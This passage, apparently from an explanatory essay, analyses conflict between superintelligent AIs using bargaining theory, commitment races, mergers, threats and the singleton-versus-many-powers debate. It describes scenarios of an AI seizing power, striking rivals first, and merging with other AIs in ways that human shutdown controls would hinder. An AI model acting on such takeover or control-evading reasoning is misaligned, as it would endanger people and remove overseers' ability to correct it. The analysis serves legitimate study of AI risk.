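| **A attacks** | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The best outcome is for exactly one of them to shut down, and neither cares which. But suppose A thinks B will shut down with probability *q* and otherwise keep running. A then expects 80*q* survivors if it keeps running, 80(1 − *q*) if it shuts down and 75 if it attacks, so attacking is best when *q* is between about 6% and 94%. B would rather lose its engine than let the two engines cancel out. But if B reasons the same way as A, they destroy both engines and everyone on the moon dies. Two AIs can therefore end up in a deadly conflict even though they share an aim, hold the same beliefs and trust each other's motives.

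An AI that expected to be attacked would do better not to attack, so mutual destruction isn't an equilibrium. But if the AIs cannot assign themselves different roles, the best policy that both can follow is to attack about 32% of the time and otherwise be equally likely to keep running or shut down. The expected number of survivors is then about 51, compared with 40 if neither could attack. A shared rule giving the northward engine priority would raise this to 80, with no attacks.

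Agents with different values can also make incompatible commitments, but each would want the other to yield. Because A and B share an aim, they only need a method for deciding which of them yields.

### What communication leaves unsolved

If contact were restored in time, A could solve the problem with one message saying that it was shutting down. B would have no reason to doubt it, since A would gain nothing by lying. Communication therefore solves most problems of this kind between AIs that share a language and an aim, provided that messages arrive in time and get read. In the computing-budget experiment described earlier, messages helped the Claude teams, but the teams still missed most of the possible value.

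Distance makes timing harder to coordinate. Two AIs might each announce at the same moment that they will shut down, and then each restart on hearing the other's announcement. They could resolve this within an hour if they were on planets ten light-minutes apart. At four light-years, a question and its answer would take eight years, and each AI would learn of the other's decisions four years late.

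An irreversible commitment can help if the other AI sees it before making its own. If Whiff has visibly pushed the button, Poof knows to push too. Such commitments are dangerous when both AIs make them before either can see what the other has done. For example, two AIs might send probes they can't recall to the same uninhabited star system, with incompatible plans for it. They could reduce the risk by instructing each probe to give way if it arrives second. This would work without prior contact, but only if both AIs thought of compatible rules.

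At a first meeting, the AIs may also have no common language and no proof that they share an aim. They could choose actions that make sense under several interpretations, as Alice does when she removes the wall, but such actions can use a lot of resources. Waiting is often the simplest safe action. An eight-year exchange of messages is a short delay if the project will last for millions of years, so two patient AIs could postpone most of their irreversible decisions until they had agreed on a plan. The asteroid case is more dangerous because the moon's inhabitants will die if the AIs wait too long.

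## Whether disagreement must end in conflict

The two AIs on the asteroid wanted the same thing, and a single message could have saved everyone. According to the disagreement premise, AIs that want different things will come into conflict even if neither rules alone.

### Why conflict looks inevitable

In the earlier example of the paperclip and staple AIs, A wants only paperclips and B wants only staples. Matter is finite, and neither AI ever has enough of it. B is also the only power that could stop A from taking everything, which gives A a reason to disarm or destroy B even if B has done nothing hostile. B has the same reason to disarm or destroy A, and each can work out that the other has it.

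*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, confrontation with humans is the dominant strategy for a capable enough AI with long-term plans, meaning its best choice whatever the humans do. The paper does not cover conflict between AIs, but two superintelligences might have even more to fear from each other than from humans.

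Moral disagreement can be a worse source of conflict than competition for resources. A paperclip maximiser may compete with a staple maximiser for metal, but it has no objection to staples themselves. But if superintelligence A considers what superintelligence B does on B's own planet an atrocity, A loses something by leaving B alone, even when there is plenty of room for both.

All this explains why A would prefer a world without B, but not why A would start a war, since A would suffer losses in a war and might still fail to eliminate B.

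### Fearon's bargaining model

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight when both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100. The winner of a war would take everything, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves B with between 30 and 50, so both get more than they would expect from war.

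In general, if A wins with probability *p*, the prize is worth 1 and war does damage worth *c*ₐ to A and *c*ᵦ to B, both prefer to war any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ. This bargaining range has width *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ, so it exists whenever war is damaging. Opposed values can't eliminate it, because the model already assumes that whatever one side gains in the division, the other loses.

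Intense disagreement can make the range very narrow, though. The costs in the model are relative to the prize, so they shrink as the prize becomes more important. If A and B disagreed over a galaxy, and war would cost each only 0.1 on the same scale of 100, a settlement would have to give A between 59.9 and 60.1. A small error in either side's estimates could then lead to war.

Many historians think that leaders often want the wars they start, because they expect to gain more than they lose. Fearon replies that such leaders would gain even more from the same result without the losses, so an explanation of war must show why the two sides don't find a settlement that avoids them. His argument that such a settlement exists assumes only that there is a true probability of each side winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. An AI that values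 each extra tonne of matter as much as the last is neutral about gambling, so it satisfies the second assumption.

Clifton builds on this work to list the causes of destructive conflict between agents that maximise expected utility. He argues that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. The main causes are private information, an inability to make binding commitments, and miscoordination. He also considers prizes that the parties can't divide.

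### Private information

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 80%. Each then expects 70 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both 70. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds, so at least one side must know something the other doesn't. But then they could agree by sharing what they know, so a full explanation must include why they don't share it.

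The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows one reason disagreement can end in conflict even when one side is willing to compromise. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew more about the quality of its own untested army. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about that army, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

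Agreement about the odds isn't always enough for peace either. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and both know that A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it. War would do A 10 units of harm, but A is unsure how much it would harm B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that the harm to B would be 30 and a 40% chance that it would be 10. If A demands slightly less than 70, B will accept in either case. If A demands slightly less than 90, B will accept only if war would do it 30 units of harm. The larger demand gives A an expected value of about 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, so A does better by making it, despite a 40% risk of war.

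B could tell A that a war would cost B only 10, but B would want A to believe this even if the true figure were 30, so A learns nothing from the message. Germany had this problem with Russia in July 1914. Fearon notes that Russia warned Germany it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff. Mobilising troops is a costly signal that makes such a warning more believable, but it also makes war more likely.

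Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure and its workings are hard to interpret. Two superintelligences would be better at analysing each other than humans would be at analysing them.

If they could prove their strength, it might not stay private for long. The strongest possible B would reveal its strength to get a better deal. A would then conclude that a silent B was not the strongest, so the next strongest would do better to reveal its strength too, and so on down to the weakest. Clifton cites this argument but notes that it can fail when disclosure would expose a weakness or a secret plan. His solution is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its strength and its secret weapon only if A first binds itself not to exploit what it learns. They then hold a lottery that gives B the same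 chance of winning as a war would, and neither suffers the damage of fighting. This works only if A can bind itself.

### Promises that neither side can keep

Two AIs can know everything about each other and still fight. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the one who is shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

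In the bargaining model, this happens when there is a large advantage in striking first. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first but only a 45% chance if B does. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack, and B expects 55 − 10 = 45. A peaceful division would have to total at least 110 to deter both attacks, but there are only 100 points to divide. Both sides would still prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which neither had surprised the other. The problem arises whenever the first-strike advantage, here 75 − 45 = 30 points, exceeds the combined cost of war, here 20. It can arise even when the two sides understand each other perfectly, unlike conflict between friendly AIs that mistrust each other's motives.

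Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been enough to cause a war by themselves. Many European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived for years with the same weapons without doing so. He thinks that first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes other problems more dangerous.

Changes in relative power may be a greater danger for AIs, since a superintelligence might improve itself quickly. Suppose A would have a 30% chance of winning a war today, but an upgrade next year will raise this to 80%. If B fights now, it expects 70 − 10 = 60. If it waits, A can demand almost 90, because B would then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from war. A expects just 20 from a war today, so it would gladly promise B a permanent 65. But A would have no reason to keep the promise after the upgrade, and B knows this. If nearly all the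 value at stake lies in the years after the upgrade, B should attack now. Fearon points out that the declining side in this case attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

The thing in dispute can also be a source of power. Powell (2006) discusses bargaining over territory that affects future bargaining strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Two AIs disputing power stations or computing hardware would have the same problem. If B gives A a tenth of its hardware to keep the peace, A will be stronger when it makes its next demand.

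One remedy is to make the deal before either side knows which will become stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree, under this uncertainty, to share some future resources. Both could prefer this to gambling on becoming dominant and taking everything. But whichever side becomes stronger will later want to break the deal, so the scenario also requires AI systems that can commit themselves to it and third parties that can enforce the agreement.

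### Prizes that nobody can divide

Suppose the prize is a single holy site and neither AI will accept half of it. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole site has an expected value of 60 for A and 40 for B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts between families. He adds that states can usually make other concessions in return, or take turns, and doubts that issues are often indivisible by nature. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, the candidates could in principle have alternated, though nobody would have accepted this in practice.

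A lottery also helps AIs that enjoy gambling. Suppose each AI's utility is proportional to the square of its share, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. If the whole prize is still worth 100, A needs about 71 units to match its expected 50 from war, and B needs about 55 to match its 30. No division gives both enough, but the 60–40 lottery is still better than war for both.

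If A loses the lottery, it has nothing but still expects 50 from a war, so it will fight unless it has bound itself to accept the result. Powell shows that when a prize is indivisible, there are still settlements both sides prefer to war, contrary to what Fearon had supposed. The lack of a commitment to honour a settlement can prevent the two sides from reaching one.

### Incompatible commitments

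Binding commitments would solve many of these problems, but they could also lock AIs into incompatible demands. In an example from a 2026 research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs, two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has built. If both build these successors before they can check, they are stuck with demands that add up to 120%.

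Each AI may prefer to commit to its demand without exceptions, even though promising to withdraw it if it clashes with the other's might seem safer. An AI known to back down would encourage the other to make a high demand.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 forum post by Daniel Kokotajlo, explains why the AIs might rush to make commitments. In Chicken, the driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first wins, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve. An AI that thinks for longer would choose a better commitment, but it might first learn that its rival has already made one. Both may therefore commit before they have thought enough. If they do so without seeing each other's choice, neither can back down to avoid conflict.

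Two AIs can come into conflict even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullying but define a fair share differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose 100 units are available, and neither side gets anything without an agreement. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A insists on 67 units and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117, and each regards the other as the bully.

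A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligences needn't rush to commit. Each could avoid looking at the other's commitment until it had carefully chosen its own, and each could make its punishments proportionate. In the post's example, both AIs demand 51% of a pie and destroy part of the other's share in proportion to how far they fall short. Each ends up with 47%, which is a small loss compared with all-out war. The post's author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI might gain by yielding to opponents that made stubborn commitments without knowing it would yield, since this would avoid a fight without encouraging others to copy them. But if AIs yield in such cases, stubbornness becomes advantageous again. The author still thinks proportionate punishments might stop a small overlap in demands from becoming a disaster.

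The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends safe Pareto improvements, which reduce the harm from a clash without changing what either side demands. For example, two AIs could agree to simulate a war if their demands prove incompatible, and to accept the result. In the original example, A would then expect 60 instead of 50, and B 40 instead of 30. The AIs wouldn't have to agree on what was fair. But each might demand more if war were less harmful, so each would want evidence that the other's demands hadn't risen. The group expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out.

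### What greater intelligence would solve

The researcher Allan Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. The idea is plausible for much of the list above. Better methods of inspection would reduce private information, and AIs that could rewrite themselves or build successors could make promises they couldn't later break. Binding promises would also let them use lotteries to settle disputes over prizes that can't be divided.

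Clifton's three doubts about inspection, described earlier, also apply to promises. Two of them are that pausing to become more transparent may be dangerous and that destructive weapons may arrive before good inspection does. These mainly concern a period of transition, so two superintelligences that got through it would be safer. The third doubt, that some civilisations may be too complex to verify, might never go away.

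Incompatible commitments are harder to eliminate because they don't result from a lack of credibility. An AI may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to, and making the commitment unbreakable only makes a clash worse. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, so that AIs whose first demands clash move to a second round of bargaining, then a third. He also warns that a small improvement in credibility could do harm by encouraging AIs to make and carry out more threats.

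### Merging

Two AIs might avoid the problem of keeping promises by merging. In a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side has secrets. A merger avoids some of these problems, but human companies then have to manage employees whose interests differ from the company's. AIs could avoid this too by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it.

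Dai argues that building a joint successor would make verification easier. Two AIs that traded would have to keep checking each other for as long as their agreement lasted, but they would need to check the successor only while they were building it. Each could inspect every part as it was added, which seems easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The successor would then have no rival to cheat and no separate interests to protect. If AIs reasoned this way, a whole society of them might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

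The weights would depend on what each AI could get without a deal. Suppose each AI's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the square root of its share of the prize, so each additional unit of resources adds less utility. With the same odds of victory and a war cost of 0.1, A's expected utility from war is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. A would get the same utility from a peaceful 25% share of the resources, and B from 9%. A successor that gave A's utility function a weight of 0.5 would divide the resources equally, and one that gave it a weight of 0.6 would allocate about 69% to A's projects. Any weight between about 0.37 and 0.76 would be better than war for both, so they would still have to bargain over the weight and could still make incompatible demands.

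Weighted averages work badly for AIs whose utility rises linearly with resources. If A's weight were 0.51, the successor would turn everything into paperclips, because each unit of matter would add slightly more to the average in that form, and B would get nothing. At exactly equal weights, the successor would be indifferent between all divisions. Two such AIs would need to specify the division directly, or let a lottery decide which utility function the successor maximised.

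To handle different beliefs, Dai suggests averaging the AIs' priors as well as their utility functions. But in Critch and Russell's cake example, a robot built this way would assign even odds to a red or green cake and always cut it in half, although Alice and Bob would both rather bet on the colour.

A merger also requires each side to hand over everything. If A secretly kept some weapons or a backup copy of itself, it could attack the successor later, and checking the successor's code wouldn't reveal what A had kept. Minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined aim, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had all done so. But Dai notes that when only two groups are left, there may be no third party.

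Human control could prevent a merger. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post, Dai considers an AI whose makers can shut down or change both it and any successor it builds. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that lacked these controls or answered to different people. If merging gives AIs a competitive advantage, makers who keep control of their AI will put it at a disadvantage. Two companies could agree to control the joint successor together, but they would have to trust each other, and humans can't inspect one another's minds.

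### Agents that want the other side to lose

So far, A and B have cared only about what they get for themselves. Clifton treats agents that value conflict separately, because their wars may not be costly in his sense. Examples are a purely spiteful agent and an unforgiving one, which would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. He thinks both extremes are unlikely, but milder versions make every other cause of war more dangerous.

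To see how this happens in the bargaining model, suppose each AI's utility is its own resources minus *s* times the other's resources. If *s* is 0, the AIs are indifferent to each other, and if *s* is 1, each wants to harm the other as much as benefit itself.

| Value of *s* for both AIs | Divisions that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0 | A gets between 50 and 70 |
| ½ | A gets between about 57 and 63 |
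| 1 | None |

When *s* is 1, each side's satisfaction at the other's losses cancels out its own losses, so war no longer leaves either side worse off overall.

AIs might acquire such preferences in training. Clifton points out that if developers select the agents that perform best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by sacrificing some of its own performance to harm them. Moral beliefs could have the same effect, since an AI that believed wrongdoers deserve to suffer might regard a war against them as partly worthwhile in itself.

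An AI that considers its neighbour's way of life an atrocity can have the same utilities as a spiteful AI, because both want the neighbour to have fewer resources. Their motives still matter for peace, because the first AI can offer its neighbour resources in exchange for changing its practices, while the neighbour has nothing to trade with an AI that wants it to suffer.

### Moral trade

Paying someone to behave better by one's own standards is a simple form of moral trade. The essay *Convergence and Compromise*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, describes a trade without payment between Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about preventing littering. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved.

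Much larger trades might be possible in space. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, although their ethics would still differ. Two AIs with different values can sometimes use the same resources. If A values only bliss and B values only wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. If these beings were 90% as good by each standard as the best specialised ones, each AI would get 90% of what it could have achieved with all the resources itself, compared with 50% if they had split them equally.

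Forethought expects superintelligence to help groups strike such deals by making contracts reliable and negotiation easy. It also expects that some reasons to trade will remain however far technology advances. For instance, one group might care about nearby resources while another doesn't mind how far away they are, or one might want its resources sooner than the other.

The gains from trade are smallest between agents that, like the paperclip and staple maximisers, value every extra galaxy as much as the last and have very particular ideas about how to use it. Unless some object serves as both a paperclip and a staple, the two maximisers can't do much better than divide the matter between them. Groups that agree on nearly everything can have the same difficulty if they disagree about how to use the same resources. Even with little to gain from trade, the two maximisers would still have a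 reason not to fight, because dividing the matter peacefully would spare them both the losses of a war.

### Threats

Moral disagreement also creates opportunities for extortion. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he pays, she will spend the resources on things he doesn't value. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Two AIs with a common aim can't exploit each other like this.

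A few threats, if carried out, could outweigh all the gains from trade. Suppose an AI uses 1% of all resources to create the worst outcomes possible by some moral view, and the other 99% go to the best outcomes possible. If good and bad count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98 out of a possible 100, a loss of only 2. But if the bad outcomes are 100 times as bad as the good ones are good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so by that view the future would be worse than nothing.

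Threats could do harm even if nobody carried them out. Forethought suggests that agents with the correct ethics might be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to agents with fewer scruples. It also doubts that the parties could easily agree on a law against such threats. Existing law prohibits blackmail and threats of violence but has no clear general rule for telling harmful threats from hard bargaining.

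Clifton describes a possible defence called a surrogate goal. Bob's AI could give itself a new aversion to something harmless, such as simulated clouds, and respond to threats to simulate clouds exactly as it would to threats against animals. If simulating clouds is slightly easier for Alice, she will threaten to do that instead. Bob's AI would still sometimes give in, so the method doesn't stop extortion, but if Alice ever carried out her threat, no animals would suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that developers could rule this out by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

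### From disagreement to fighting

The disagreement premise is partly right, because opposed aims can waste resources even in peacetime. Each side's share of a peaceful settlement depends on how well it would do in a war, so both have a reason to arm. Suppose A spends 5 on weapons to raise its chance of winning from 60% to 70%, and B spends 5 to bring it back to 60%. They will probably agree on the same division as before, but each is 5 worse off. This is a costly conflict by the definition used earlier, even though there has been no war. The AIs could avoid it with a treaty limiting weapons, but only if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

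Two singletons could disagree without going to war. The original dilemma used *d* as both the chance that they disagree and the chance of conflict. If "conflict" means war, the chance of conflict should be *d* × *q*, where *q* is the chance that a disagreement leads to fighting, leaving aside wars between AIs that agree. If *d* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.2, the chance of war is 6%, not 30%. The value of *q* depends on how much the two sides can hide, how suddenly their relative power changes, what they have committed themselves to, and whether either wants the other to suffer. The same moral disagreement could come with very different values of *q*, so the dilemma also needs some reason to think that singletons wouldn't make *q* higher.

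## Whether singletons make conflict more or less likely

In a hypothetical case, 100 settlements of equal size surround one star. Half hold one ethics, half hold another, and nobody ever changes their mind. All 100 could live under one singleton, each ethics could have its own singleton, or every settlement could be independent. According to the disagreement premise, there would be conflict even without singletons, so having two of them should make no difference.

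To compare the arrangements, suppose any two independent powers with different ethics have a 0.1% chance of going to war in a given century, regardless of their size or what the other powers do.

| Arrangement | Pairs of powers that disagree | Chance of at least one war | Settlements involved in each war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One singleton | 0 | 0% | None |
| Two singletons | 1 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100 independent settlements | 2,500 | 92% | 2 |

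Replacing 100 independent settlements with two singletons would reduce the number of possible quarrels from 2,500 to one, but a war between the singletons would involve everybody. If each possible quarrel between settlements had a 0.1% chance of causing a war in a century, the settlements would average 2.5 wars a century, involving about 5% of the population in total. Two singletons would match that average if their chance of war were 5%, or 50 times the chance for a pair of settlements. Even then, the independent settlements would be much less likely to lose everything in one war, unless alliances turned small wars into general ones.

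The table assumes that a quarrel is equally dangerous in every arrangement. Much of the argument about singletons is over whether that is true.

### The case for a single authority

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discusses Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which vast numbers of minds live peacefully in independent communities called polises. He objects that Egan never explains why the peace lasts, since one aggressor is enough to start a war. Suppose each new superintelligence runs its own polis by its own values. Most may be good, but Yudkowsky compares the process to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up, where the ace is an AI that attacks everyone within reach. If one new AI in 100 is an aggressor, the chance of at least one is about 2% with two AIs, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. A single authority could end the process after the first AI by preventing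 anyone from building a rival.

An aggressor does less harm if others can defend themselves. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it destroys only those whom no existing superintelligence protects. But he thinks perfect defences would create a worse moral problem, the "hell polis", whose rulers could torture trillions of minds while outsiders could not get in to stop them. He therefore expects a friendly superintelligence to become a "Sysop", an operating system for the solar system. It might leave people alone unless they tried to torture someone or aim a laser at a neighbour's house, in which case the attempt would fail.

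Yudkowsky accepts that this case depends on predictions. If someone showed that neither aggressors nor hell polises were a real danger, he would no longer have a reason to want a Sysop. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* conjectures, similarly to the card argument, that if even one of several AIs would do at least as well by seizing power as by keeping the peace, the only equilibrium involves some conflict. This remains unproved because the paper's formal results cover only one AI and one human.

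Powers that never fight can still waste resources. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their 2008 posts, Yudkowsky argues that many powers able to attack one another would use huge amounts of resources on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, he adds, they would also race to seize anything unclaimed.

Suppose a star system is worth 100 to whoever reaches it first, a slow probe costs 5, and a fast one costs 20. If two powers both send slow probes, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 5 = 45. But each does better by sending a fast probe whatever the other does, so both send one and expect only 50 − 20 = 30. If five powers send fast probes, each expects 20 − 20 = 0, because the probes together cost as much as the system is worth. A single authority could avoid this waste by selling the system before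 anyone set off.

Paliskara and colleagues found an advantage for a single coordinator and observed separate agents making up claims, which gives this argument some support. But the coordinator was instructed to serve every user, and a singleton would not necessarily have a similar aim.

### The danger of trying to create one

Hanson objects mainly to how a singleton would come about. In *Total Tech Wars*, he argues that a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. A side that thinks its opponent will accept only complete victory may stop cooperating and put everything into winning, which forces the opponent to do the same. Treating a technology as winner-takes-all can therefore start the war people fear. Hanson says that if a project announced a plan for its AI to take over the world, it would sound to him like a declaration of total war on everyone else.

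Yudkowsky replies that expectations can decide the outcome only if sharing discoveries would stop any one project from dominating. He thinks AI is different because a single further discovery could let its owner take over, however much the projects had already shared. An AI with unfriendly goals might then get 10 units of utility from trade and 1,000 from taking over, so it would take over. Hanson doubts that progress would be so sudden. He points out that if a takeover needed two years of preparation and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI.

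Good intentions don't remove the danger of conflict. Hanson imagines a dozen people standing around a ring that makes its owner invincible. He would try to grab it if he believed that the group couldn't reach a deal and that someone else was about to take it, and if he expected to use it better. He accepts that the others might regard this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

Shared values might make developers less desperate to win such a race. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI to act on what humanity would want after reflection, rather than on its makers' politics. He expected projects with this plan to cooperate more easily than a libertarian project and a social democratic one. Hanson replied that many people would still see the plan as an act of war, because its makers would be imposing their own choice of procedure on everyone.

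States now face a version of the same problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race between the United States and China could trigger a war. It would involve optimism on both sides and fear of a shift in power, two causes of war described earlier. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a secret cyberattack could leave one side weaker than it realised.

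Whether a singleton would be worth this risk depends partly on how long its peace would last. Suppose the attempt to create one has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophic war but guarantees peace afterwards, while a world of many powers has a 1% chance of such a war each century. The cumulative risk is then lower with many powers for about the first 22 centuries, and lower with the singleton after that. The original dilemma leaves out the risk of the attempt because it starts with two singletons that already exist.

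### Deterrence by many powers

More cards in the deck mean more aggressors, but they also mean more powers to resist them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the problem of how likely it is that a single superintelligence will end up dominant. In their simplest model, the first AI to become powerful attacks the second, and it wins if

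attack time < lag time + defence time.

The lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3 days. The defence is ready on day 18, so both AIs survive. If the lag were 60 days, the attack would come before the second AI could begin its defence, and only the first AI would survive.

Extra rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader must defeat all of them to rule alone. Suppose it has an independent 80% chance of defeating each rival, and assigns a utility of 100 to victory, 0 to failure and 50 to peace. Against one rival, an attack has an expected utility of 80, so the leader attacks. Against ten, its chance of victory is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which lowers the expected utility to about 11, so it keeps the peace. This protection would largely disappear if all ten ran similar software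 and one flaw could disable them all.

The same moral disagreement could therefore lead to war between two singletons and to peace among eleven independent powers, which is a counterexample to the disagreement premise.

The likelihood of conflict depends heavily on whether attack is easier than defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cyberwarfare when both sides invest little. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly every flaw is much safer. On this account, the danger is greatest when the powers are new, so Yudkowsky's ace of spades would do less damage if it turned up late.

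Other participants in the 2008 debate argued that neighbours could stop a hell polis too. A hundred of them could aim weapons at it and demand that it release its victims, and even selfish neighbours might help in order to seize its resources. They would first have to discover the torture, though, and a computer full of suffering minds might look like any other from a distance. Regular audits of how each power used its resources could help. But if the powers enforced a common rule this reliably, Bostrom might count the arrangement as a singleton.

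### Staying united and correcting mistakes

The essay in Palladium disputes the table's assumption that there would be no war under a singleton. It argues that any large agency needs specialised parts, such as armies, industries and cities, whose practical interests conflict even if they agree on ultimate values. An outside threat can make them cooperate, but a power without rivals faces none, so its parts compete for control and occasionally go to war.

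This argument relies heavily on examples of human minds and institutions. A city's leaders want money and influence for their own city, but a superintelligence could build subordinates that cared only about a common aim. The Palladium essay also cites mathematical results, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to suggest that no reasoning system can fully model its own consequences. But a mind could fail to predict itself perfectly without splitting into armed factions. If the essay is still right, each of two rival singletons would hold together better than a lone one, because the other would be an outside threat. Each would therefore have a reason to keep the rivalry going.

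A singleton with bad values can be worse if it stays united than if it falls apart, because nobody else has the power to correct it. Critics in the 2008 debate cited Lord Acton's warning about absolute power and feared that a tyrant who gained control would never lose it. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that humans tend to abuse power because evolution favoured those who did, and that a designed mind need not share this tendency. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of corruption, but it doesn't help if the mind had the wrong values from the start. A well-meaning singleton could at least reverse a mistake by dissolving itself if it decided that a world of many powers would be better, whereas nobody could recall a wave of independent colonists.

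### When two singletons meet

Two singletons have no third party to enforce their agreements. Suppose A could gain 30 by breaking a treaty with B, and A's trade with each partner is worth 5. If B and ten other powers would all stop trading with A in response, A would lose 55, so it keeps the treaty. If B is the only other power, A would lose only 5, so it breaks the treaty. Two singletons therefore have a greater need to merge or make promises they cannot break.

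Each side could also lose its whole domain. A defeated singleton has no ally to restore it and no neutral country where survivors can take refuge. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to avoid war, but also to strike first if war seems unavoidable. A singleton that had faced no rivals for thousands of years might have let its defences lapse, which would make a surprise attack on it more tempting.

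On the other hand, two parties can negotiate more easily than many. A hundred independent powers form 4,950 pairs, and each power may hope that others will enforce the peace. One power that refused to sign a treaty could start a war that the other 99 had agreed to avoid. Two singletons need only one treaty, and each has only one rival to inspect. Each also controls all the weapons in its domain, so it can ensure that everyone there keeps the treaty.

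Two singletons meeting for the first time might be less likely to fight if neither knows which is ahead. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack, because it is less confident of winning, and more reason to build defences, because its rival may be ahead and about to attack. Singletons from different stars could easily have this uncertainty. But the models assume that a completed defence works against every later attack, and two growing superintelligences couldn't count on that.

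### Who is protected by peace between AIs

The arrangement with the fewest wars between AIs may not be the safest for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humans have roughly a 10% chance of being safe. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values. Humans might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with many superintelligences than with one, although they warn that persistent wars between AIs could kill humans as bystanders.

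A second singleton would protect humans less if it always agreed with the first. If each had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, and they acquired their values independently, the chance that at least one shared humanity's values would be 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the two always agreed, the chance would be only 10%. Their agreement would keep them from fighting, but it would also mean that neither would defend humans against the other.

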